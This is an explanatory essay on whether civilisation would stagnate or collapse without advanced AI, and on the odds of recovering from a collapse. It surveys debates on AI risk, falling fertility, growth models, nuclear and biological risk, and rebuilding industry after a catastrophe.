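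Intelligence alone might not be enough to protect people from biological attack. Bernard describes two ways AI could make them safe. If technology turns out to favour defence, better research would produce better protection. If it favours attack, AI would have to stop people from using the weapons, and the necessary monitoring might be politically unacceptable. Nobody knows which it will favour. War between great powers could be an even harder problem because its causes are political, and Bernard thinks it may be more difficult to prevent than many natural disasters.

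AI that falls short of superintelligence could increase these dangers before it reduces them. In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose fivefold, to 1.5%, if AI models could match a team of expert virologists at solving laboratory problems, and fell back to about 0.4% if governments and companies also adopted strong safeguards. These figures are opinions, not measurements, and an epidemic of that size would not come close to causing human extinction.

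Alexander is fairly optimistic on this point. He expects companies to train their models heavily against helping with biological weapons, and governments to ban openly available models after the first serious scare. He also worries about war, since a country losing the race to superintelligence might attack the likely winner with nuclear weapons.

The order in which capabilities arrive may matter as much as what AI can eventually do. An attacker needs only one capable system and the means to act on its advice, while a defender may have to change hospitals, factories and laws across the world. Alexander thinks there is an even chance that AI will take more than ten years to go from being able to do 90% of knowledge work to actually doing half of it. During those years, AI could help attackers while many defences were still only plans. Any deaths from this extra danger would count as part of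 the transition risk, because they would not have happened without AI.

AI might also help with defence before it becomes superintelligent, for instance by spotting unusual outbreaks or speeding up vaccine research. If these systems worked well enough, a world that stopped short of superintelligence could have most of the protection without the risk of takeover. The case for going further depends on whether only a superintelligence could handle the remaining dangers.

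### Replies to Alexander

In an email that Alexander printed with his post, Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, objected that he treated AI development too much as the default and did not consider that alignment might never succeed. Many supporters of a pause want a long one, during which researchers might solve the problem, governments might put effective rules in place or, failing both, people would at least stay alive. If alignment is impossible, the risk from AI is close to 100% instead of 20%, and even a 50% chance of collapse without advanced AI is clearly better. Alexander's 20% presumably includes some chance that alignment is impossible, but an average does not help a planner who could learn more during a pause before deciding.

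In an email also printed with the post, Matthew Barnett opposed an indefinite pause because he thought that keeping one in force would require extreme international pressure. Alexander had replied that people a century ago would have thought California needed a police state to restrict housing as severely as it now does. Barnett pointed out that the US Supreme Court upheld zoning in 1926, so such restrictions were already conceivable. He added that an AI ban would have to be far stricter than housing restrictions, because banning AI in the United States achieves little if someone can train it in Switzerland.

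Barnett then accused Alexander of holding two predictions to different standards. Alexander took seriously the idea that authoritarianism, mob rule and genetic decline would impoverish the world, but he was much more sceptical that governments would attempt a clumsy global ban on AI. Barnett thought the two predictions were about equally wild. It is fair to ask for equally good evidence for both, though Barnett's objection doesn't show that decline is unlikely.

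Alexander replied that a government can have the power to do something without anyone expecting it to happen. A 99% tax on the middle class would be legal in the United States, for example, but it would surprise most people. He conceded that governments often stop an activity almost by accident, by making it annoying. Rules might slow progress in chips and algorithms so much that civilisation loses the ability to advance before AI becomes easy to build. He thought this more likely than a global police state. In that case, decline would be one cause of AI never being built, as well as a result of it.

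David Mathers replied in the top comment on a copy of the post at the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. He went through the links Alexander gave to support the prediction of decline and argued that none came close to showing a serious risk of collapse. One was about scientific and technological progress slowing down, not going backwards. Another described "cost disease", the tendency of services such as education to become more expensive as other industries grow more productive. Cost disease has accompanied two centuries of growth, and a second commenter added that growth causes it, since it occurs when some industries improve faster than others.

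Mathers found the links on politics no stronger. One discussed how some definitions of democracy could permit totalitarian rule, but did not argue that such rule was becoming more likely. Another complained of intolerance of dissent in the United States, but the Soviet Union and China had economic growth under far less tolerant governments. The linked article on population and genetics, by Alexander himself, mostly argued that the dangers were smaller than some people believe. He expected the world's population to still be growing slightly in 2100, and any genetic effect on average intelligence to be very small.

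Mathers makes a strong case that Alexander's sources describe slowdown and discontent rather than collapse. His argument doesn't apply to the biological danger, because none of the links he discusses is about it. But forecasters put the chance that sudden disasters will destroy civilisation this century far below 50%, so unless they are badly wrong about biology, most of Alexander's figure has to come from gradual decline.

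## Whether civilisation would decline slowly without advanced AI

The slower causes of decline that Alexander describes could lead to slower growth, a plateau or a collapse, but much of the evidence for them points only to slower growth.

### Falling population

A population stays the same size in the long run if women have about 2.1 children each. The United Nations (2024) projected that the world's population would grow from 8.2 billion to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. It put fertility at 2.3 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990, according to a summary by the research institute IISD. A decade earlier, the UN put the chance that the population would peak this century at 30%. It now puts the chance at 80%, as ThePrint's *Global peak, ageing population & low fertility rates* reported.

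Newer estimates are lower still. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) conclude in *Terra Incognita* that humanity is probably already below replacement fertility, which no war or pandemic had ever caused. According to Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, they put the world's replacement rate nearer 2.2 than 2.1, because more children die in poor countries, and expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056. Fertility has fallen most steeply in low- and middle-income countries, where forecasters had expected births to keep the global average up. Alexander's forecast of slight population growth in 2100 now looks too high.

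If women have 1.4 children on average and replacement is 2.1, each generation is two-thirds the size of the one before. The table starts from 9 billion people and leaves out the delay before the population shrinks, while older, larger generations are still alive.

| Births per woman | After 1 generation | After 3 | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 7.7 billion | 5.7 billion | 4.2 billion | 1.9 billion |
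| 1.4 | 6.0 billion | 2.7 billion | 1.2 billion | 156 million |
| 1.0 | 4.3 billion | 1.0 billion | 220 million | 5 million |

If women averaged 1.4 births each, then after ten generations, or about 300 years, the whole world would have only slightly more people than Russia has today. Such low rates are plausible. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick guess that fertility will stay near 1 in East Asia, 1.2 in Latin America and 1.5 in northern Europe, and that only very religious societies will sustain 1.8.

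The economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears, who wrote *After the Spike* (2025), a book about depopulation, stress that fertility doesn't have to keep falling for this to happen. The decline would continue indefinitely, they write, at any steady rate below two children for every two adults. One of their projections, which *Immer weniger Babies* reproduces, has 16 million births a year by 2300, down from 146 million a few years ago.

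Even so, at 1.4 births per woman, it would take about 36 generations, or more than a thousand years, for the population to fall from 9 billion to below 5,000. If fertility returned to replacement before then, the population would settle at the size it had reached. *Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2023) finds that the size of a future stable population depends on when fertility recovers. A recovery after five generations would leave 1.2 billion people, about as many as were alive in the first half of the nineteenth century, when the industrial revolution was already under way.

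### Whether birth rates would recover

The historical record gives little reason to expect fertility to recover soon. In *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, Geruso and Spears (2026) distinguish the birth rate in a given year from the number of children that women born in the same period have over their lifetimes. A subsidy can raise the birth rate by persuading people to have children earlier, without changing how many they have in total. Where lifetime fertility has fallen to a low level, it has so far not rebounded. Money alone doesn't seem to be enough. In Singapore, one of the richest countries in Asia, fertility fell from 1.24 to 0.87 in a decade.

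The main reply is that some groups still have large families and will make up a growing share of the population. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, mentions ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel, whose fertility has been above seven children per woman in recent decades. Jason Collins, quoted in First Things' *Fertility Is Going to Go Up*, expects natural selection to also spread genetic traits that lead people to have more children. In the models he built with Oliver Richards, fertility usually rises back above replacement within a few generations.

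A small group with high fertility can reverse a population decline if its descendants keep having large families. Suppose 1% of a population of 9 billion have four children per woman and everyone else has 1.4. After four generations, the population falls to about 2.9 billion, and the group makes up 40% of it. After three more generations, the population is back to about 8.7 billion.

The result changes if children leave the group. A group with four children per woman grows only if more than about 53% of them stay and have large families themselves, because 4 × 0.53 is roughly 2.1, the replacement rate. If half of them adopt the habits of the majority, the group shrinks too. The group's fertility can also fall, as it has almost everywhere else. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues argue in *Intergenerational transmission is not sufficient for positive long-term population growth* that passing on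 a tendency towards larger families cannot prevent depopulation if even the children of large families eventually choose to have fewer than two children.

Nobody can be confident about whether the population would keep falling over three centuries or start growing again. Most children raised in very insular groups such as the Amish stay in the group, so a reversal is a serious possibility, but it might come only after the population had fallen by more than half.

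### What a shrinking population does to growth

A shrinking population doesn't have to become poorer. *Which Economies Grow with Shrinking Populations?* notes that Japan's population has been falling for 15 years and China's for four, and that output per person can rise even when total output falls. In a commentary summarised by the research institute IIASA, the demographers Wolfgang Lutz and Guillaume Marois say fertility is unlikely to rebound, but they think persistently low fertility can be sustainable and even economically desirable.

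Jones is less optimistic because, in the models that many economists use, living standards rise over the long run when people discover new ideas. Everyone can use the same idea at the same time, so a better vaccine helps a billion people as easily as a thousand. A larger population discovers more ideas, and everyone in it benefits from them.

In the simplest version of his model, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the number of people. If the population shrinks by 1% a year, the growth rate shrinks by 1% a year as well. A growth rate that starts at g and falls at a rate of η has only g/η of total growth left to deliver, so income per person approaches

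y* = y₀ × e^(g/η)

where y₀ is income today. With g and η both at 1%, people end up about 2.7 times as rich as they are now and then stop getting richer. Jones calls this the Empty Planet result: living standards level off while the population gradually vanishes.

In the kind of model Jones uses, the plateau happens because the population keeps shrinking. A small but constant population would keep adding ideas, because everyone who works has some chance of discovering something, and incomes would keep rising, though perhaps ever more slowly. In other models, incomes stop rising altogether when the population is small, because too few customers remain to make research worth paying for.

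For living standards to fall, people would have to lose knowledge. Jones leaves this out of his main model but notes that historians know of civilisations that declined and lost fundamental ideas. If knowledge decayed at a constant rate while the population shrank, incomes would eventually decline. He cites an argument about Tasmania, whose small population lost technology over thousands of years, and nearby Flinders Island, whose people died out. Michael Kremer, the economist who suggested that these cases might show knowledge decaying, thought such losses probably had limited importance for the world as a whole. A billion people with libraries and digital archives could preserve knowledge much better than a few thousand people on an island. But some knowledge exists only in the practice of skilled workers, and a shrinking population might no longer include enough customers to keep the most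 specialised factories open.

Jones also finds that a society can wait too long to change course. In his model, parents ignore how their children's ideas will benefit everyone else, so they have fewer children than would be best for society. A subsidy could correct this. But as knowledge accumulates and the population shrinks, each additional person's ideas add less to existing knowledge, until the benefit is too small to justify the extra births. From then on, even the policy that is best for each family line leads to an empty planet.

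If the population shrinks by 0.5% a year, as Jones assumes, this happens when productivity growth drops below about 0.1% a year. If productivity growth starts at 2%, that point is roughly 260 years away under his equations. Jones says his results are not a forecast. He lists several developments that could prevent this outcome, including AI that produces ideas, medicine that greatly reduces mortality, and the growth of high-fertility groups.

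### Research that gets harder

Growth might slow even with a stable population, because each advance may take more work than the last. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues compared the rate of progress in a field with the number of researchers working on it. The density of computer chips had doubled about every two years for decades, but keeping up that pace came to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. American maize yields rose fairly steadily, while research on better maize seed increased more than twentyfold between 1969 and 2009.

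A single number, β, summarises their results by measuring how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 3, as some of their estimates suggest, every time technology becomes twice as productive, it takes 2³ = 8 times as many researchers to keep it improving at the same percentage rate.

If the number of researchers stays the same and productivity is initially growing by 1% a year, then with β at 3, productivity takes about 233 years to double and nearly 1,900 more to double again. At a constant 1%, it would double every 70 years. This is severe stagnation, but productivity never falls, because old ideas keep working. The ideas that doubled chip density in 1975 still work, however hard the next doubling is. Harder research on its own only slows growth. For living standards to fall, something else would have to happen, such as the loss of knowledge or the exhaustion of resources.

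Population decline also does more damage when research is harder. Using Bloom and colleagues' estimates, Jones finds that a population shrinking by 1% a year would end up only 60% to 90% richer than today, instead of 170% richer. Most of the slowdown would come early. With β at 3, his formula implies that annual growth falls from 1% to about 0.13% within a century. At 1.4 births per woman, the population would shrink by about 1.35% a year and end up about 50% to 70% richer than today.

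Growth could slow even before the number of researchers falls. In *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*, the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner cites an estimate that about 1.7 percentage points of America's 2% annual growth since the 1950s came from temporary sources. One was rising education, which can't continue forever because people can't spend their whole lives in school. But he also points to the many talented people in China and India who never had the chance to do research, and to the women whom past barriers kept from becoming inventors. Drawing on such talent could offset a falling population for decades, though not indefinitely.

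None of these estimates implies a collapse. A world 60% richer than today's would have far more than it needed to supply itself with food and electricity. An ageing population would make this harder, since fewer workers would support each retired person, and governments with large debts and pension promises could face serious crises. But the ratio of old to young would stabilise once fertility settled at a steady rate.

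### A world culture that drifts

Robin Hanson, the economist behind the model of fast-expanding alien civilisations, has a more general theory of decline. People copy most of their habits and values from others without working out whether they are useful. Hanson argues that this used to work well because the world had many thousands of small cultures, and those with harmful habits tended to lose out to their neighbours through famine, disease or war. Trade, travel and mass media have since merged them into a few very large cultures whose elites have similar outlooks. Wealth and peace have made mistakes less damaging, and values now change faster.

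He thinks the whole world can drift into habits that make it less able to sustain itself, because so few cultures are left and they face so little penalty for error. Low fertility is his main example. He expects innovation to nearly stop as the population shrinks, perhaps for centuries, until insular groups with large families have replaced today's dominant culture.

Some of the evidence on fertility fits this theory. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick find that none of the usual explanations accounts for the worldwide fall, and they suggest that modern life itself is responsible. In a society built around large organisations and formal qualifications, a third child is expensive and childlessness has few drawbacks. Such societies now exist even in low-income countries. But they call this a conjecture, reached more by ruling out alternatives than by direct evidence. They also find that the trend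 common to all countries peaked in 1978, and that separate trends within each country explain today's decline. These trends are nearly all downward, so the countries may still share a cause, but the result isn't clear evidence of a single world culture.

Critics can accept that culture affects birth rates but doubt that harmful habits will go uncorrected. States still compete, and a government that sees its army and tax base shrinking has a strong reason to experiment. Bad business practices can still bankrupt firms. Countries can also copy one another's successes, an advantage of a connected world that Hanson may understate. And a habit can be bad for a culture's growth without being bad for the people who have it, since many people have small families because they want to.

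Hanson compares the groups he expects to take over with the early Christians, who grew from a tiny sect to a majority of the Roman Empire. Doubling every 40 years for 300 years would have multiplied their numbers about 180 times. But many of them were converts, and historians know too little about Roman birth rates to say how much large families contributed. Modern groups would also have to keep their children from leaving for an attractive majority culture that the children could see on any phone.

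Even if Hanson is right, his scenario would be a long interruption followed by a different civilisation. Whether it involved a collapse would depend on whether the groups that took over kept industry running. Some, like the Amish, restrict the technology they use, but ultra-Orthodox Jews live in and depend on a modern economy. A culture that grew from 1% of the population to nearly all of it would also have to run the power stations and hospitals itself, which could change its attitude to technical education.

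Genetic decline, another slow cause on Alexander's list, adds little, since he himself expects its effect to be very small.

### Whether stagnation would lead to collapse

A civilisation that stopped advancing would still have nuclear weapons and the ability to engineer viruses. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell argue that stagnation is safe only if existing technology is safe. If it isn't, growth can lower the total risk by bringing protective inventions sooner and by making people rich enough to give up more of their income for safety. In their model, the yearly risk may rise at first and then fall as people spend more on protection, and faster growth can shorten the dangerous period.

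Suppose existing weapons create a 0.2% risk of destruction each year until someone develops good defences against them. If the defences take 200 years, the total risk is 33%. If research proceeds at half the speed and takes 400 years, the risk is 55%. If research stops before anyone develops them, destruction is eventually almost certain.

A slower pace looks much better if new inventions are the main source of danger. Suppose civilisation will invent ten dangerous technologies, and each has a 3% chance of destroying it when it first appears. The total risk is about 26% whether they arrive over one century or five. If stagnation means civilisation only ever invents three of them, the risk falls to 9%. A slower pace could also reduce the 3% risk from each technology, because governments would have more time to prepare rules and defences for it before the next one arrived.

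The balance between these effects depends on how much of the risk comes from technologies people already have. On a plateau, biological risk might keep rising as existing techniques became cheaper, though vaccines and air filters could also spread without new discoveries. Aschenbrenner and Trammell's more optimistic argument for growth holds only if people spend their extra wealth on safety, and governments have often neglected dangers they could easily afford to reduce.

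Today's forecasts suggest this kind of exposure would take a very long time to kill everyone. The tournament experts' estimates for extinction from engineered pandemics and nuclear war add up to about 1.55% by 2100, or 0.02% a year. At that rate, civilisation would have an even chance of lasting about 3,500 years, or nearly 70,000 years using the superforecasters' estimates. Collapse is more likely than extinction, so it would probably come sooner.

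Population decline could make such a disaster worse. In *With a Whimper*, Spears and Geruso (2023) argue that a small population is more vulnerable to extinction, because it might not survive a threat that a large population could withstand. A pandemic that killed 99.99% of people would leave 900,000 survivors out of 9 billion, but fewer than 16,000 out of the 156 million who would remain after ten generations at 1.4 births per woman. A smaller population would also have fewer scientists to develop a vaccine, though it would have fewer people able to create the virus.

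## Whether a collapse would be permanent

A collapse is permanent only if no lasting industrial recovery ever follows it. If Earth can support complex life for another billion years, a dark age of ten thousand years would take up a thousandth of one per cent of that time. On an impersonal view, the loss could therefore be very small. On a person-affecting view, such a dark age might as well be permanent, because nobody alive today would see it end.

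People's estimates of the odds of recovery also affect what they choose to work on. *Modelling the odds of recovery from civilizational collapse* describes one camp that would make preventing collapse or helping survivors recover a top priority, and another that thinks recovery is already so likely that work to prevent extinction or dystopia would do more good.

### Four possible outcomes

| After the collapse | Permanent collapse? | Long-term loss |
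|---|---|---|
| The survivors die out | No, this is human extinction | Everything, unless another species takes humanity's place |
| They live on without industry | Yes | Nearly everything, compared with a future among the stars |
| They recover, with worse values or institutions | No | Anything from almost nothing to more than extinction would cost |
| They rise and fall repeatedly | Yes, if the cycle never ends in lasting recovery | Depends on how long and how good the better periods are |

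*irrecoverable collapse* argues that a collapse that reduced the number of future lives by about 99.9% should worry us for the same reason extinction does. Whether life without industry would be such a large loss depends on how people fed themselves and on what future we compare it with. Earth could support about 10 million hunter-gatherers with very simple tools, or perhaps 3 billion skilled subsistence farmers. If people lived 40 years on average, there would be 250 billion hunter-gatherer lives or 75 trillion farmer lives over a million years. An industrial world of 8 billion people living to 80 would have 100 trillion lives in the same period. The hunter-gatherers' future has 99.75% fewer lives than the industrial one, but the farmers' has only 25% fewer.

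This sum counts a short, hard life the same as a long, comfortable one, so it overstates the value of the farming future. Even so, someone who expects humanity to stay on Earth whatever happens could put a high value on a permanent world of farms. Compared with a civilisation that spread to other stars, all three futures would have almost no value.

### Whether the survivors would die out

In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, Luisa Rodriguez (2020) asked whether a collapse would kill off the survivors within about a generation. She defined collapse as nearly all the world's critical systems, such as industrial farming, power and government, failing together for more than six months. She drew on background reading, interviews with experts, and rough calculations for three hypothetical catastrophes.

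| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Her view of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure and a nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Similar damage, from a war that also used biological weapons | Fairly unlikely |

In the mildest case, she doubts that civilisation would collapse everywhere. If it did, the food and other supplies left in shops and warehouses would support billions of people for several months to a year. She expects fighting over these supplies to leave perhaps 10 to 100 million survivors, who could live on what remained for between a year and a decade or more. They could spend that time learning to farm and fish. Many would already know how, since between one and two billion people probably live by subsistence farming now.

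A nuclear winter would make this much harder. In the models she cites, a war between the United States and Russia lowers temperatures by 10–30°C in the Northern Hemisphere but by only 5–10°C in the Southern. People could probably keep farming in parts of Australia and New Zealand, and the cold would last ten years at most. She also estimates that lethal fallout from today's arsenals would cover up to 7.5% of the Northern Hemisphere's land, which could kill enormous numbers of people without reaching everyone.

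Rodriguez's case that the 800,000 survivors would probably not all die out relies on their being scattered. If n separate groups each die out with probability q, the chance that they all do is qⁿ. With 800 groups of 1,000 people and q at 99%, that is about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 10,000 and the same q, it is 45%. But she thinks 90% is the highest reasonable q for groups of that size, which lowers the chance to about 1 in 5,000.

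She points out that the formula assumes the groups' fates are independent. If there is a 10% chance of something that kills all of them, such as a pathogen that persists in wild animals, the chance of extinction is at least 10%, however many groups there are. Being scattered protects people from bad harvests and local epidemics, so dangers that reach every group probably account for most of the remaining risk.

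Rodriguez takes 100 to 1,000 people as the minimum for a population to last without serious inbreeding. The anthropologist Cameron Smith (2014) arrived at a much higher figure, 14,000 to 44,000, for a starship voyage lasting several generations. Even 44,000 is about one in 180,000 people alive today. A population that falls below the minimum may still survive. Some 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago.

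She judged that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. These figures are rough, since she spent at most ten hours on each question and called her work a first step. But they would have to be far too low for the death of 90% of humanity to make extinction likely.

### Skills, seeds and farmland

Some people with great physical advantages have starved in places where others lived well. Rodriguez discusses the Franklin expedition, whose men died in the Arctic because they couldn't hunt as the local Inuit did, and the explorers Burke and Wills, who failed to survive in Australia. One of the few edible plants there, nardoo, slowly depletes the body's vitamin B1 unless prepared correctly. Rodriguez searched a popular survival handbook for the knowledge these expeditions lacked and found nearly all of it or a close substitute.

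Staying alive takes far less knowledge than rebuilding industry, and people can lose a useful technique even when they can still see what it produced. For more than a thousand years, Europeans could walk into the Pantheon in Rome but didn't know how to make concrete as good as the concrete in its dome.

Survivors today would have books on this subject, which the Romans' successors mostly lacked. The world has around 2.6 million libraries, many of them in countries that no nuclear power has a reason to attack. Most abandoned books would rot within decades in a damp climate, but those in dry regions could last for centuries. Some skills can't be learned from books, so recovery would be much easier if it began while people who had run power stations and factories were still alive to teach others.

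Survivors would start with far better crops than ancient farmers had. Maize, for example, descends from a wild grass with tiny ears, and people spent thousands of years breeding it into the modern plant. But many commercial varieties are hybrids, whose seeds give uneven harvests the following year. Survivors would therefore need traditional varieties, which seed banks store and many subsistence farmers still grow.

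Lewis Dartnell's *The Knowledge* (2014), a guide to rebuilding civilisation from scratch, describes how to keep soil fertile without a chemical industry. Wood ash supplies potassium, manure supplies nitrogen and crushed bones supply phosphorus. With these and good crop rotation, one farm worker could feed several other people, leaving them free to make tools or teach. A population a hundredth the size of today's would also have so much land that it could choose to farm only the best of it.

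### Industry without coal

Metals would be easier to find than they were the first time. Miners have already dug them up, and they are now concentrated in cities as steel beams and copper wire. Exposed steel would rust away over the centuries, but rust is iron oxide, the same kind of material ironworkers smelt as ore.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill is optimistic about recovery, but coal is his main reservation. Melting and smelting need a great deal of heat, and past generations have already burned much of the coal that was easiest to reach. Happier World's *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, a video based on his chapter about collapse, explains that 80 million survivors (about as many people as were alive in 2500 BC) would still have most of their machines, tools and knowledge and would probably rebuild industry. Rebuilding would be extremely difficult if coal became hard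 to get.

MacAskill (2022) says he knows of only one other detailed treatment of recovery, Dartnell's 2015 Aeon essay *Could we reboot a modern civilisation without fossil fuels?* Dartnell considers what could replace coal and oil. Water and wind can drive machinery and generate electricity with fairly simple equipment. Wood can power engines, as it did in Europe during the Second World War, when drivers fitted their cars with burners that turned it into gas. Charcoal, which is wood baked without air, burns hot enough to smelt iron, and Brazilian ironworks still use it.

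The hardest part is producing enough heat to make steel, bricks, cement and glass on an industrial scale. Dartnell concludes that an industrial revolution without coal would be "at a minimum, very difficult". The historian E. A. Wrigley estimated that replacing the coal burned in England and Wales in 1800 with wood would have required about a third of their land as woodland. By 1850, it would have required one and a half times their total land area.

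Wood could supply much more energy per person to a small population than to today's. The world has about 4 billion hectares of forest, or 50 hectares for each of 80 million survivors. If each hectare grew one tonne of dry wood a year, containing about 5,000 kilowatt-hours of energy, each person's share would be 250,000 kilowatt-hours a year. The average American uses about 90,000. With 8 billion people, each share would be only 2,500. Making charcoal wastes more than half of the energy, and people would have to cut the wood and move it without lorries. Still, there would be enough to start an industrial economy in well-forested places. It is still disputed whether people could learn to build dams, solar panels or nuclear reactors before such an economy outgrew its forests.

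The world has about a trillion tonnes of known coal reserves, more than a century's supply at today's rate of use, and some of that coal is close enough to the surface to dig with simple tools. Survivors of a collapse this century would probably have coal in some regions, but unless people stop burning it soon, there might be none left after a collapse in the distant future.

### An unstable climate

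People began farming independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age, about 11,700 years ago. They had been as intelligent as we are long before then, so the obvious explanation is that the earlier climate was too harsh and changeable for crops. Farming seems to come easily to people when the climate is fairly stable, which is encouraging for recovery from a collapse if the climate stays that way.

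*Our Hunter Gatherer future* (2019) predicts that global warming will bring back the unstable climate of the ice ages and make farming impossible again. Models suggest that Earth could warm by 3–4°C by 2100 and eventually by 8°C or more. In *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, Luke Kemp, a researcher on societal collapse, writes that warming might be hard to stop because some parts of the climate system have thresholds beyond which a change sustains itself. Of 16 such parts that scientists have assessed, six are likely to pass their thresholds at 1.5–2°C of warming, including the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica.

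Ending farming worldwide would take much more than that. A hotter climate wouldn't necessarily vary from year to year as the ice-age climate did, and crops would have to fail in every large region, including those that are too cold to farm now. But survivors couldn't wait for the heat to pass, as they could with a nuclear winter, because some of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels stays in the air for tens of thousands of years. Burning the remaining coal before a collapse would therefore leave survivors with less fuel and a worse climate. If the collapse came early, this damage would be smaller, since most emissions would stop with industry.

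### How long recovery could take

Unlike farming, which began many times, industry began only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. This is weak evidence that the industrial revolution was a lucky accident, because steam engines and factories spread so quickly that no other society had time to invent them independently. Some historians think that Rome and Song-dynasty China, which mass-produced iron in the eleventh century, came close to industrializing. Others think Britain had a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture of invention.

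Survivors could wait for such a combination if nothing killed them first. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall (2019) used the age of our species to put the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes below 1 in 14,000. Using the much longer history of the genus *Homo*, they put it below 1 in 870,000. Suppose a farming society has the same chance of industrialising every year and takes 10,000 years on average, about as long as it took the first time. The chance that it industrialises before natural causes wipe it out is 58% at the first limit and 99% at the second. Both figures are pessimistic, because the real risk is lower than the limit and survivors would know that industry was possible.

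The population might also take a long time to recover. Growing from 80 million to 8 billion would take about 460 years at 1% a year and 4,600 years at 0.1%, which is closer to the pre-industrial rate. People used to small families might not start having six children, particularly if they still had contraceptives. But recovery doesn't require 8 billion people, since industry began in a world of fewer than one billion.

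### What past collapses can show

Past disasters give some reason to think that a collapse would not be permanent. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans, but the population was back to its earlier level two centuries later. A Happier World also gives the example of Hiroshima, where the atomic bomb killed around 140,000 people and damaged 90% of the buildings. Some trains and the water pumps were working within days, and the population had recovered within a decade.

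Help could reach Hiroshima from the rest of Japan, and later from other countries. Larger collapses were regional too. When the Bronze Age civilisations of the eastern Mediterranean fell around 1200 BC, the Hittite state and the palaces of Mycenaean Greece disappeared, while Egypt and Assyria survived, though weakened. After the western Roman Empire fell, the eastern empire lasted another thousand years and preserved much of Greek learning. The city of Rome didn't exceed its ancient population until the 1930s, but in the intervening centuries there were large, well-run cities elsewhere, such as Constantinople and Baghdad.

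Societies have recovered from great losses when others nearby still had functioning trade and government. We can't learn much from these cases about a worldwide collapse, which would leave no such neighbours. No known collapse has killed more than 20% of the world's people, and the historical record couldn't include a permanent global collapse, because we wouldn't be here to study one.

In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Kemp argues that a collapse now would be much worse than earlier ones. "Goliath" is his name for large societies that rest on domination, in which a few people control the grain, weapons and land. When such a state fell, many of its subjects were better off without its taxes and wars, and they could return to farming or herding. Today's societies are all connected, and most people have specialised jobs and don't know how to feed themselves. The climate changes that helped bring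 down ancient states were often regional and around 1°C, whereas the world may now warm by 3°C. Rulers used to fight over the remains of an empire with swords, but they now have about 10,000 nuclear weapons.

Rodriguez describes an experiment that gives some support to Kemp's point about connection. Participants ran imaginary companies that each supplied power to ten cities. Some could move spare power between cities, which saved money and tempted them to keep smaller reserves. Their systems were 35 times as likely as the others to fail in all ten cities at once. Real economies save money in a similar way, for instance when several hospitals share one stock of ventilators.

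Most of the experts Rodriguez interviewed thought it exceedingly unlikely that every critical system in the world would fail, even after a pandemic that killed half of humanity. A few disagreed, and Dartnell is among those who think civilisation would probably collapse after such a loss, or a smaller one. If any large region kept its industry running, it could keep civilisation going, as Constantinople once did, and the collapse wouldn't be worldwide.

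Kemp's reasons also apply more strongly to how many people would die than to how long a collapse would last. People who can't grow food would be in great danger during the first year, but a century later everyone alive would be descended from people who could. Nuclear arsenals would lose much of their power without industry, because many modern warheads rely on tritium, a form of hydrogen that decays by half about every 12 years. Of his reasons, a ruined climate bears most directly on permanence, since it would still affect the survivors' distant descendants.

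### Recovering with worse values

Haydn Belfield's chapter *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk*, in the collection *How Worlds Collapse* (2023), reviews these questions. Commenting on the video, he concluded that humanity is unlikely to go extinct after a collapse or fail to recover from one, but that we can't rule out either. He thinks it matters more which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world, because they might be much worse for future progress than today's.

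He could be right even if recovery is very likely. *fruit picking as an existential risk* measures the loss from other catastrophes relative to extinction, so a loss of 0.5 means half as much expected value is destroyed as in extinction. Suppose a collapse has a 10% chance of being permanent, a loss of 1, and a 90% chance of leading to a recovered civilisation whose future is worth 20% less than ours, a loss of 0.2. The expected loss is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, and nearly two-thirds of it comes from the cases in which civilisation recovers.

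The 20% is invented, and nobody has a good way to estimate it. Most farming societies in history had slaves or serfs and gave women few rights, and survivors who returned to farming might return to those customs too. MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* that the abolition of slavery was far from inevitable. If so, a second industrial civilisation might keep slaves. The change could also be for the better, for instance if people who remembered a nuclear war built stronger institutions to prevent another. But there is no obvious reason to set the figure at zero, and a civilisation that recovered everything except its better values could spread its worse ones into space or build them into AI.

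### Repeated collapse

A civilisation that recovers can collapse again. If it has a 90% chance of recovering each time, the chance of ten recoveries in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. On average, it would recover nine times before a permanent collapse. If each cycle lasted two thousand years, those nine recoveries would take less than twenty thousand years.

The chance of recovering from a collapse might fall over time, because each industrial age would burn fuel and scatter metals that the next one needed. If it fell by 10 percentage points each time, from 90% to 50%, the chance of five recoveries in a row would be 15%, compared with 59% if it stayed at 90%. The chance of recovery could also rise for a while, since each age would leave behind more books and better crops.

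With any fixed probability below 1, a cycle that continues forever ends in permanent collapse, so the outcome depends on whether some civilisation leaves the cycle. Let e be the chance that an industrial civilisation reaches lasting safety before its next collapse, and r the chance of recovering from a collapse. It either succeeds at the first attempt, or it collapses, recovers and faces the same odds again. The chance E that it ever reaches safety is therefore e + (1 − e) × r × E, which gives

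E = e / (1 − r(1 − e))

| Chance of reaching safety in each industrial age (e) | Recovery chance 50% | Recovery chance 90% | Recovery chance 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |
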